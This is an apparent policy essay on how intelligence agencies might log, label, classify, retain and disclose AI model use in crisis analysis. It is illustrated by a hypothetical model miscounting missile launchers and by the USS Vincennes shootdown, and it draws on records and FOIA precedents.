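In the first case, the policy officer could not read a sentence that might also appear in a foreign newspaper. The analyst could get around this by retyping the sentence from report two and marking it unclassified, but the paper would then not show that a model had chosen the fact. The strict rule therefore gives analysts a reason to hide the model's role.

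The rule has a sound purpose, because models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, and an analyst who has never read the archive would not recognize them. A person who has read the intercepts can also disclose something by accident, but usually knows which facts to avoid.

The directive does not define "exposed". Answering a question does not normally change a model, so Model M's output could not draw on last week's documents unless the model's software kept a memory or someone trained it on them. A chief AI officer could therefore reasonably decide that an off-the-shelf model with no memory would not reveal earlier sessions. The analyst would still have to mark the output to reflect the documents given to the model that night. Training the model on the agency's prompt logs would probably bring it under the strict rule.

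An agency can avoid much of the overclassification by preparing in advance. It could run a separate model on each network, so that the model on the Secret network never receives Top Secret data. It could also issue a classification guide that lets a reviewer check that the cited reports contain everything in a paragraph, then mark the paragraph according to those reports. That check might have exposed the faulty total of 14 launchers. The analyst can't write such a guide at 02:00, though, and the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives acknowledged in a March notice that AI adoption often outpaces the guidance for it (ISOO, 2026).

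Agencies may also disagree about the same model, so one could use it and mark a paragraph Secret while another marks the same paragraph Top Secret. Directive 505 requires the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer to work on resolving such conflicts.

### Why a log can be more secret than the paper

The options paper shows what officials read on one night, while a log also shows what people wanted to know. Suppose policy staff put these questions to a model over five days:

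- Which ports near the missile bases can take a 200-meter ship?
- How much fuel does the country import through them?
- Which companies insure its tankers?
- How have governments justified naval blockades in law?
- Which neighboring countries would let our ships refuel?

A log of questions put to an AI system could suggest that the government is considering a blockade, even if public sources could answer most of the questions and no single question reveals a plan. If the log also showed an analyst asking on three nights where a missile brigade had gone, a foreign government could infer that the Americans had lost track of it.

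Obama's executive order on classification lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that none of them reveals alone and that would damage national security if disclosed. A log of grammar corrections would probably not qualify, but the five questions might.

In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning when it let the CIA refuse a request for the names of researchers and institutions in MKULTRA, the agency's Cold War research program on controlling human behavior. The Court reasoned that adversaries can learn something valuable from an agency's inquiries. It gave the example of a CIA subscription to an obscure but public Eastern European technical journal. The journal might stop being useful if a rival learned that the CIA subscribed to it. A log of retrieved documents would contain many such clues.

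Deleting the text from the log would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a rival could still learn from the times of the prompts. At 50 exchanges a day, one analyst produces 12,500 prompts a year, and a sudden burst from the missile desk at 02:00 would show that the Americans had noticed something. A full log would also expose the raw reports, which may describe human sources that the summary leaves out.

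An agency may not classify information to conceal an administrative error or avoid embarrassment, so it could not lawfully use classification to hide that the convoy was counted twice. But the log would also contain eleven Secret reports, so the agency would have a legitimate reason to withhold most of the evidence.

### The November 2026 breach

Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed a breach of a system that the CIA and ODNI used to analyze open-source intelligence, which comes from public and commercial data. *The New York Times* first reported the breach on 24 November. Cooper (2026), in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, reported that an anonymous source told the Associated Press that the breach involved no classified information and that the problem had been resolved. It remained unclear who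 the hackers were and what they took. Backus and Miller (2026), in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, relayed the *Times*'s report that the breach was also believed to have exposed other agencies' information.

The data could be sensitive even though it was unclassified. Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026) quotes the *Times* as reporting that purchased data can be highly revealing when combined with other data. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that anyone who could see analysts' searches would learn about American intelligence priorities and blind spots. No report indicates that the hackers took search records, so his warning is about what such a system could reveal.

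The breach is weak evidence about the safety of classified logs. Bernstein pointed out that open-source systems are hard to secure because they have to connect to the public internet, which classified networks don't. But an analyst may ask an open-source tool and a classified tool about the same missile units on the same day. If the agency stores each log beside the tool that made it, the prompts to the open-source tool will be on the more exposed system. The agency could instead send those prompts through a one-way link to a classified store and delete the originals.

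Classified networks are vulnerable to insiders. WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied hundreds of thousands of files from a shared classified network. To reduce this risk, an agency could require two people's approval to open a prompt log and could record everyone who reads it.

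### How labels disappear when a paper travels

Under ODNI's Directive 206, an endnote about Model M can be lost each time the analyst's product reaches a wider audience.

| Version | What happens to the endnote |
|---|---|
| Original product | The agency keeps it in full on file |
| Tearline version, a less secret text that can be detached and shared | The endnotes come before the tearline, so they may not travel with the text below it |
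| Downgraded copy | The agency keeps, changes or removes it, depending on its sensitivity |
| Public release | The agency removes it |

Suppose Agency A sends an ally a downgraded copy that gives "about 14 launchers" and no endnote. The ally's analysts would not know that a model had calculated the total. If they repeated the figure in their own assessment and sent that to Washington, the same faulty sum could look like confirmation by a foreign service.

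If an endnote uses the intelligence community's standard identifier for a source, the directive allows the identifier to stay in a downgraded copy even when the rest of the endnote is removed, because these identifiers are unclassified and releasable. An ally who saw the identifier could ask Agency A what it referred to, but probably could not open the file. The directive makes no similar exception when sourcing is removed for public release.

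A plain sentence in the main text, such as "A language model drafted this paragraph", might stay in a document longer than an endnote would. It names no system or source, and the rules on removing sourcing information don't obviously cover it. Someone preparing a shorter version could still cut it, so agencies would need a rule that the sentence stays with the paragraph.

Secrecy can also prevent a label from being written. The secrecy exception to Directive 505's notification rule makes the most sense for details such as the model's name and version, which could help a rival look for the model's weaknesses. Withholding the fact that a model wrote a paragraph is harder to justify now that the CIA has announced plans to put AI in all its analytic platforms. But even that fact could sometimes be revealing. For example, a note that AI had translated thousands of messages in a rare dialect would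 show that the agency had collected them.

The directive doesn't require an agency to record why it withheld a notice, or to reconsider the decision later. A reader therefore can't tell when an agency has used the exception. An agency could at least keep the notice and the reason for withholding it in the original file, where an inspector could find them.

### Who could inspect a classified log?

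An agency's inspector general is the outsider most likely to read the 02:00 log. Inspectors general have broad legal access to their own agencies' records, with exceptions. For example, the CIA's director can block an inquiry to protect vital national-security interests, but must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. An inspector may also need separate permission for each restricted program whose information appears in the log. An inspector at Agency A has no automatic right to read Agency B's logs.

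Congressional committees can ask for the log or ask an inspector general to investigate. The Pentagon inspector general's office reviewed policies on sharing sensitive and classified information over non-government apps after the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an assessment (DoD OIG, 2025). The report was marked SECRET//NOFORN, and the public received a redacted version. By law, the executive branch must keep the intelligence committees informed, with due regard for protecting sources and methods. In practice, committees often have to negotiate for raw material such as prompts.

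The National Archives can inspect agencies in two ways, both limited. Its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) can visit agencies to check whether they classify information properly, but an agency head who sees an exceptional risk can ask the President to deny access, and ISOO must wait for the answer. Special access programs have tighter limits than ordinary Top Secret material, and for the most sensitive of them the agency can limit access to ISOO's director alone. The Archivist can also inspect how agencies keep records, but needs approval from the agency head or the President to see records restricted for national-security reasons. Neither inspection would normally look for errors by an AI model, such as a miscount of missile launchers.

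Historians can sometimes see records that are still classified. An agency may waive the need-to-know requirement for a historical researcher, though the researcher must still be eligible for access to classified information.

### What the public could eventually see

A member of the public who requested the 02:00 log under FOIA would probably receive little. Exemption 1, reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that other statutes protect, including intelligence sources and methods. The CIA used it in *Sims*, where Justices Thurgood Marshall and William Brennan agreed with the result but objected that the Court's broad definition of an intelligence source upset the balance Congress had struck between secrecy and public access. Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold many drafts and internal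 recommendations that are less than 25 years old.

If the log's existence is classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one. A requester would then not even learn whether a model was involved.

Anyone in the United States can instead ask an agency to review a specific document for declassification. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the agency that produced the information decides these requests, while Congress or the President makes the final decision under some other procedures. The requester has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is difficult for a chatbot session that no public document mentions. Material produced by White House staff is exempt while the President they serve is in office.

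Appeals go to a panel of senior officials, whose decisions only the President can overturn. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. New procedures let the panel send such cases back to the agencies and track them, but it is too early to know whether this will shorten the wait.

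The remaining route is automatic declassification after 25 years. If the agency's copy of the options paper has permanent historical value, it should be declassified on 31 December 2051. The agency can seek exemptions that extend this to 2076 or 2101, and in rare cases beyond, for example to protect a human source. If the agency files its records in five-year blocks, a paper from 2026 may not be declassified until 25 years after the last record in its block, which could be the end of 2055. Other agencies may also need to review a log that includes their reports.

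Automatic declassification applies only to permanent records. If the agency treats the log as temporary, it can destroy the log on schedule, probably decades before 2051. Historians could then read that the President had been told of 14 launchers, but they could not find out that a model had added them up.

### One archive or many?

One argument for a central archive of AI logs is that it would help investigators trace errors that cross agencies. If Agency A's total reappears in papers from Agencies B and C, an investigator could trace it in a single search. The strongest argument is that the archive would be outside each agency's control. An agency that holds the only copy of its log can delete the evidence of its own mistake, and the Signal case showed how badly enforcement works when the officials who must report a loss are involved in it.

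The case for short retention in separate compartments, like the case for need-to-know, is that it limits what one breach can expose. Nobody can steal a deleted log, and a thief who breaks into one compartment can't combine its contents with the rest.

The choice between one central archive and separate agency stores depends on whether the damage comes from individual entries or from combining them. Suppose a central archive has a 1% chance of a breach each year, while each of 18 agencies, with less money for security, has a 2% chance of losing its own store. With separate stores, there is a 30% chance of at least one breach a year, and an average of 2% of all logs are stolen each year, compared with 1% for the central archive. If each stolen entry did the same harm regardless of what else was stolen, the central archive would be better.

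Now suppose all the harm comes from comparing two agencies' logs. A breach of the central archive exposes every pair of logs, so any given pair has a 1% chance of exposure each year. With separate stores, thieves would have to break into both, and the chance of that is 2% × 2%, or 0.04%. The central archive is 25 times as likely to expose a given pair. These percentages are invented, and a flaw in software that all 18 agencies used would make a breach of both stores much more likely. But the compilation rule and *Sims* both suggest that much of the harm comes from combining entries, which favors separate stores.

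An agency could still give up some control over its log without handing over the text. Directive 505's model registry is a partial precedent, because it is central but lets agencies keep specially restricted entries in separate registries. For logs, each agency could keep the full text in its own compartments, while an independent office held an index of each session's record number, custodian, deletion date and hash. The index would then show whether the agency had altered a session or deleted it early.

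A hash can reveal the contents of a predictable entry. Someone who knew that an entry contained only a launcher count between 0 and 99 could hash all 100 possibilities and see which one matched. Adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this, as long as the agency stores that number with the original. The index would still reveal when each agency was busy, so it would probably need to be classified too.

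An agency could also reduce the amount of material at risk by keeping sessions for long periods only if they were used in decision papers. But someone, or preferably the software, would have to link each session to its paper. If the policy staff copied the four paragraphs without the record number, the agency might delete the session as routine.

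## Can logging and labelling keep pace with a crisis?

The 02:00 analyst has two hours before a policy official starts drafting options, and four before the National Security Council meets. Software can save a prompt or attach metadata to a file without slowing anyone down. Checking a source, writing a descriptor or deciding how much a model influenced a paragraph takes minutes from someone who also has to finish the summary. Automatic logging should therefore work about as well in a crisis as at other times, but people will be tempted to skip the steps they have to do by hand.

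### A time budget for the 02:00 summary

Suppose the analyst must hand over the four paragraphs at 04:00. Rewriting two of them takes 25 minutes, a supervisor's review takes 15, and phone calls and newly arrived reports take 20. That leaves 60 of the 120 minutes for the tasks in the table. All the times are assumptions. The last column assumes software that fills in details it already has on record, such as the model version and the date of each report.

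| Task | Minutes by hand | Minutes with software |
|---|---|---|
| Save the prompt, output, settings and eleven reports | 10 | 0 |
| Write eleven endnotes | 33 | 6 |
| Write a source descriptor for the model | 10 | 4 |
| Mark each paragraph as model-drafted or revised | 4 | 1 |
| Write a statement assessing the sources together | 10 | 10 |
| Check the launcher total against the reports | 15 | 15 |
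| Total | 82 | 36 |

An analyst who logs and labels by hand runs 22 minutes over the time available. With software, the analyst has 24 minutes to spare, but reading all eleven reports in full would take 66 minutes (16,500 words at 250 words a minute).

The software saves no time on the last two tasks, because both require judgment. An analyst who is running late will probably skip the check on the total, because a supervisor can't see that it was skipped, as they could with a missing endnote. Yet the check is the task most likely to catch the double-counted convoy. If the analyst had only 30 minutes and spent 15 of them rewriting, the rest should go on the check.

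Marking the paragraphs could take much longer than four minutes if people disagree about whether AI "substantially influenced" a paragraph, which is the test in ODNI's Directive 505. Labelling every paragraph whose first draft came from a model would avoid most of those disagreements, and people could decide on any exceptions after the meeting.

### Thirty days to add the sources

Section D.8 of ODNI's Directive 206 lets an agency send out a product without full sourcing if including all the sourcing in time isn't feasible, for example because of urgent requirements in a crisis. The agency must then reissue the product with all the sourcing as soon as feasible, and within 30 days.

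Under Section D.7, an agency can ask for an exemption for a whole type of product if it expects "mission critical circumstances" to keep preventing compliance. It must apply in writing and explain why the requirements are infeasible. An exemption can cover any specific provision, so an agency that produced crisis summaries every night might ask to be excused from reissuing them.

Suppose the agency sends out the four paragraphs at 04:00 without endnotes and reissues them with endnotes on the last permitted day. The sourced version would arrive 29 days and 22 hours after the meeting began. It would help analysts writing later assessments, and sourcing it might expose the faulty sum. But if the President had ordered a strike on the morning of the meeting, it would come too late to affect that decision.

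Section D.8 doesn't require the agency to mark the first version as incomplete or to point out what changed in the second. It also doesn't require White House staff to reissue the options paper that copied the paragraphs. Directive 505 is even weaker on timing. If an agency omits the notice of AI use under ODNI's exception for "operational" considerations, nothing requires it to supply the notice later. Being in a hurry would be a poor reason to omit the notice, though, because it is one sentence and takes seconds to add.

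A short note should therefore go out with the first version:

> This is an early version, and sources will follow. A language model drafted paragraphs 2 and 4 and added up the launchers. Nobody has checked whether the reports overlap. The record is A-GEN-0412, and the night missile desk can answer questions.

This note is about 30 words long. Experiments suggest that a bare "AI" label doesn't help readers find mistakes, so the note identifies the sum that nobody has checked. The sentence containing the number should still state its condition, because people copy sentences without the notes. Endnotes, model settings and the full descriptor can be added later.

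The note also lets the analyst use the two hours after the handover to do the 15-minute check at 04:00 and phone in the result well before the meeting. A better rule than the single 30-day limit would require agencies to check any figure central to the decision before officials meet, if at all possible, and allow 30 days for the rest. Any correction should go to everyone who received the first version, with the change at the top.

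Links could help too. In 2015 Directive 206 required the agencies to adopt a way for authorized readers to open cited sources without adding text to the product. The model's software already has a list of the reports the model read, so it could attach links to them without extra work for the analyst. An official with the right clearance could then open reports four and seven and compare them.

### What the USS *Vincennes* recordings could and couldn't do

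On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and recorded its data on magnetic tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared those tapes with what the crew had reported.

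The table sets the tapes beside a message the ship sent about nine and a half hours after firing.

| | The ship's message | The ship's tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | About 13,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Identification signal | Included a military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a code of the kind airliners use |

The tapes were invaluable for accountability. A naval laboratory in Virginia had preliminary results within five days. The tapes showed the plane climbing, though several people on the *Vincennes* sincerely recalled a descent. Sailors on a nearby ship, USS *Sides*, also remembered a climb, but without the tapes investigators would have had to choose between two crews' memories. The inquiry concluded that one person on the *Vincennes* who recalled a descent was remembering the plane's altitude 33 seconds after the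 missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

The data also helped explain the military code. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but the equipment that read identification signals kept reading those from near the airport for almost 90 seconds, so it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The inquiry recommended finding a way to make the equipment follow the selected aircraft. Nobody could have identified that fix from the crew's message.

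None of this helped the captain, Will Rogers, who had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The correct altitude was on a console directly in front of the officer advising Rogers on air defence, but that officer relied on spoken reports from crew members he trusted. The large shared screens could not show altitude as it changed, but they could display a short label for each aircraft, and someone had tagged this one "F-14".

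Two attempts to correct the mistake also failed. One officer saw the plane slowly climbing and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone change and the plane's late departure.

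Even afterwards, the tapes could not establish how much the false altitude mattered. The inquiry thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one piece of information would have been decisive. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Crowe still listed the false descent among the crew's mistakes at a press conference.

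The uncertainty remains partly because investigators could reconstruct which buttons many operators had pressed, but not what Rogers and two senior officers beside him had done at their consoles. They also had to rely on testimony for much of what people said over the ship's internal voice circuits. An AI log could have the same weakness if it showed everything the analyst did but not which paragraphs the officials read.

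A good record did not lead to punishment either. The inquiry recommended none. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to check the information, but Crowe opposed it and the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

In both the *Vincennes* and 02:00 cases, the system held evidence of the mistake before the decision. The crew made the mistake on the *Vincennes*, where the computer was right, and the model made it in the 02:00 case. The evidence in the 02:00 case was the 03:15 correction to report seven. The log lists everyone whose model retrieved that report, so software could send the correction to the analyst immediately, 45 minutes before the handover.

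That would make the log useful before the meeting as well as after it. In 1988, Crowe proposed a similar feature for Aegis, a display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. An agency would have to limit such alerts, perhaps to corrections that affect a figure in a current decision paper, because a night desk that received hundreds would soon ignore them.

### Calls, briefings and slow software

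In a crisis, much of the discussion happens outside any system that keeps a log. An intelligence officer briefing the President might say, "They've moved fourteen launchers," without mentioning that a model produced the count or that it may include overlap. The briefer can give the warning aloud ("a model added these up and nobody has checked the sum"), and a note-taker can record that the briefer did so. Each step takes a few seconds at most, but someone has to remember to do it.

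Directive 206's one-year retention rule covers a phone conversation or briefing that an analyst cites as a source, but not a call in which the analyst passes on a finding. Suppose the analyst does the check late and calls the White House at 05:40 to say the total is 10, not 14. If nobody notes the call or corrects the paper, investigators may later conclude that the officials acted on the wrong number when they knew the right one.

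Sending fragments of an AI-drafted paper can cause a similar problem. A policy official might text "14 launchers on the move" to a colleague who is still in a car. The log would hold the model's draft and the archive would hold the paper, but neither would hold the text message that formed the colleague's first impression.

People also choose informal tools because they are quicker. *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* (Worthy, 2025) describes a 2022 review in which Britain's information commissioner found that ministers and staff at the health department used private channels extensively. The review did not find that they were trying to avoid disclosure. Convenience may also partly explain why American officials used Signal to discuss the 2025 strikes on Yemen.

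A slow official AI tool can leave gaps in the record, because an official who has to log in twice and wait a minute for an answer may turn to a personal phone. Ordinary logging needn't cause any noticeable delay, but exact replay slows the model down, so a tool meant for crises should store the output and do without replay.

### Would officials ask less candid questions?

A complete log could also make the decision worse. At 04:10, a policy official might want to ask a model, "How would we defend doing nothing?" or "How many civilians die if the intelligence is wrong?" An official who worried that those questions could end up in a newspaper might not ask them. There may be no human expert available at that hour, so the options paper could go to the meeting without the answer.

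British ministers already have reason to expect that their prompts may become public. In January 2025 someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the complete ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle. The department refused because the history mixed personal and official prompts, and separating out the official part of a metadata file would have exceeded the legal cost limit of £600, or 24 hours' work (*Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). But it offered to consider a narrower request for the official prompts and answers in plain text. It released these on 11 March, four weeks after receiving that request (*Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025).

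The disclosed exchanges were mild. *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025) reports that Kyle asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, and that it listed ten obstacles. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told another requester that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity, though that could reflect lack of interest as easily as caution. The case shows how quickly a minister's questions can become public, but not whether the prospect of disclosure changes what ministers ask. It also shows the value of separate work accounts, which would have made the official metadata much easier to extract.

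Britain's rule now covers officials generally. In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, published guidance titled *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. Under the guidance, the prompts and outputs that staff create for work are subject to freedom of information law, and authorities must search any AI tool whose saved conversations fall within a request. They may still withhold material under the law's exemptions.

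Research on older kinds of record gives the candour objection limited support. Worthy and colleagues found no sign that freedom of information had made British civil servants record less. Officials told them they expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. Democratic Audit's *Disruptive or beneficial?* also reports no such "chilling effect" and attributes poorer records to email and mobile phones. Worthy told Canadian MPs, in evidence published by openparliament.ca, that central government's records had improved slightly and that there were a few isolated cases of thinner records in local government. The ICO's *Record keeping arguments* calls the evidence for less record-keeping "largely anecdotal". These accounts overlap because they draw heavily on work by the same small group of researchers.

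The findings on senior politicians are less reassuring. Worthy cites an inquiry in Northern Ireland which found that officials had left some meetings unrecorded to frustrate information requests. Vaughan Gething, a Welsh minister who later became first minister, told colleagues in a group chat that he was deleting its messages and noted that an information request could cover them. The people at the 06:00 meeting hold roles closer to Gething's than to a civil servant's.

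None of this research examined AI prompts, which may be more sensitive than minutes. A civil servant writes minutes knowing that others will read them, while someone questioning a chatbot may be thinking aloud. An agency could test whether retention changes what people ask by running a crisis exercise in which some teams are told that their prompts will be deleted the next day and others that inspectors could read them for five years. Researchers could then count how many teams in each group asked about civilian deaths, weak evidence or the case for doing nothing.

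The usual answer to the objection is to delay public access, as the Presidential Records Act does. Delay protects an official from press coverage in the near term, but it is less reassuring to a 35-year-old aide who hopes to run for office in 2040. A congressional committee or a hacker may also read the prompts much sooner.

An agency could also seal its logs by encrypting each session and splitting the key between, say, its records office and its inspector general, so that neither could open the session alone. Written rules would list the events that justified opening it, such as a strike that killed civilians. But officials would most fear exposure after those events, so sealing may do little to reassure them about asking the most sensitive questions. Sealing would also hinder routine audits, and the list of retrieved documents would have to stay readable if the agency wanted to send alerts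 about corrected reports.

Another option is to protect deliberations by law. Sections 35 and 36 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act can protect policy discussions and frank advice, though authorities usually have to weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. Exemption 5 of the American Freedom of Information Act gives agencies similar protection. These rules limit what the public can demand, but they don't stop leaks or keep inspectors out. The protection belongs to the government rather than to the official, so a later administration may choose to release the prompts.

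Shorter retention for exploratory questions would probably reassure officials more than any of these. An agency could delete a session after 30 days if nothing from it reached a decision paper. But a session can also shape a decision by removing an option. Suppose the official asks at 04:10 whether a diplomatic protest would work, gets a discouraging answer and leaves it off the list. The session would then be the only evidence that anyone considered a protest. For a decision on the use of force, the agency should keep every session the drafters held while preparing the paper, even if some of them ask fewer questions as a result.
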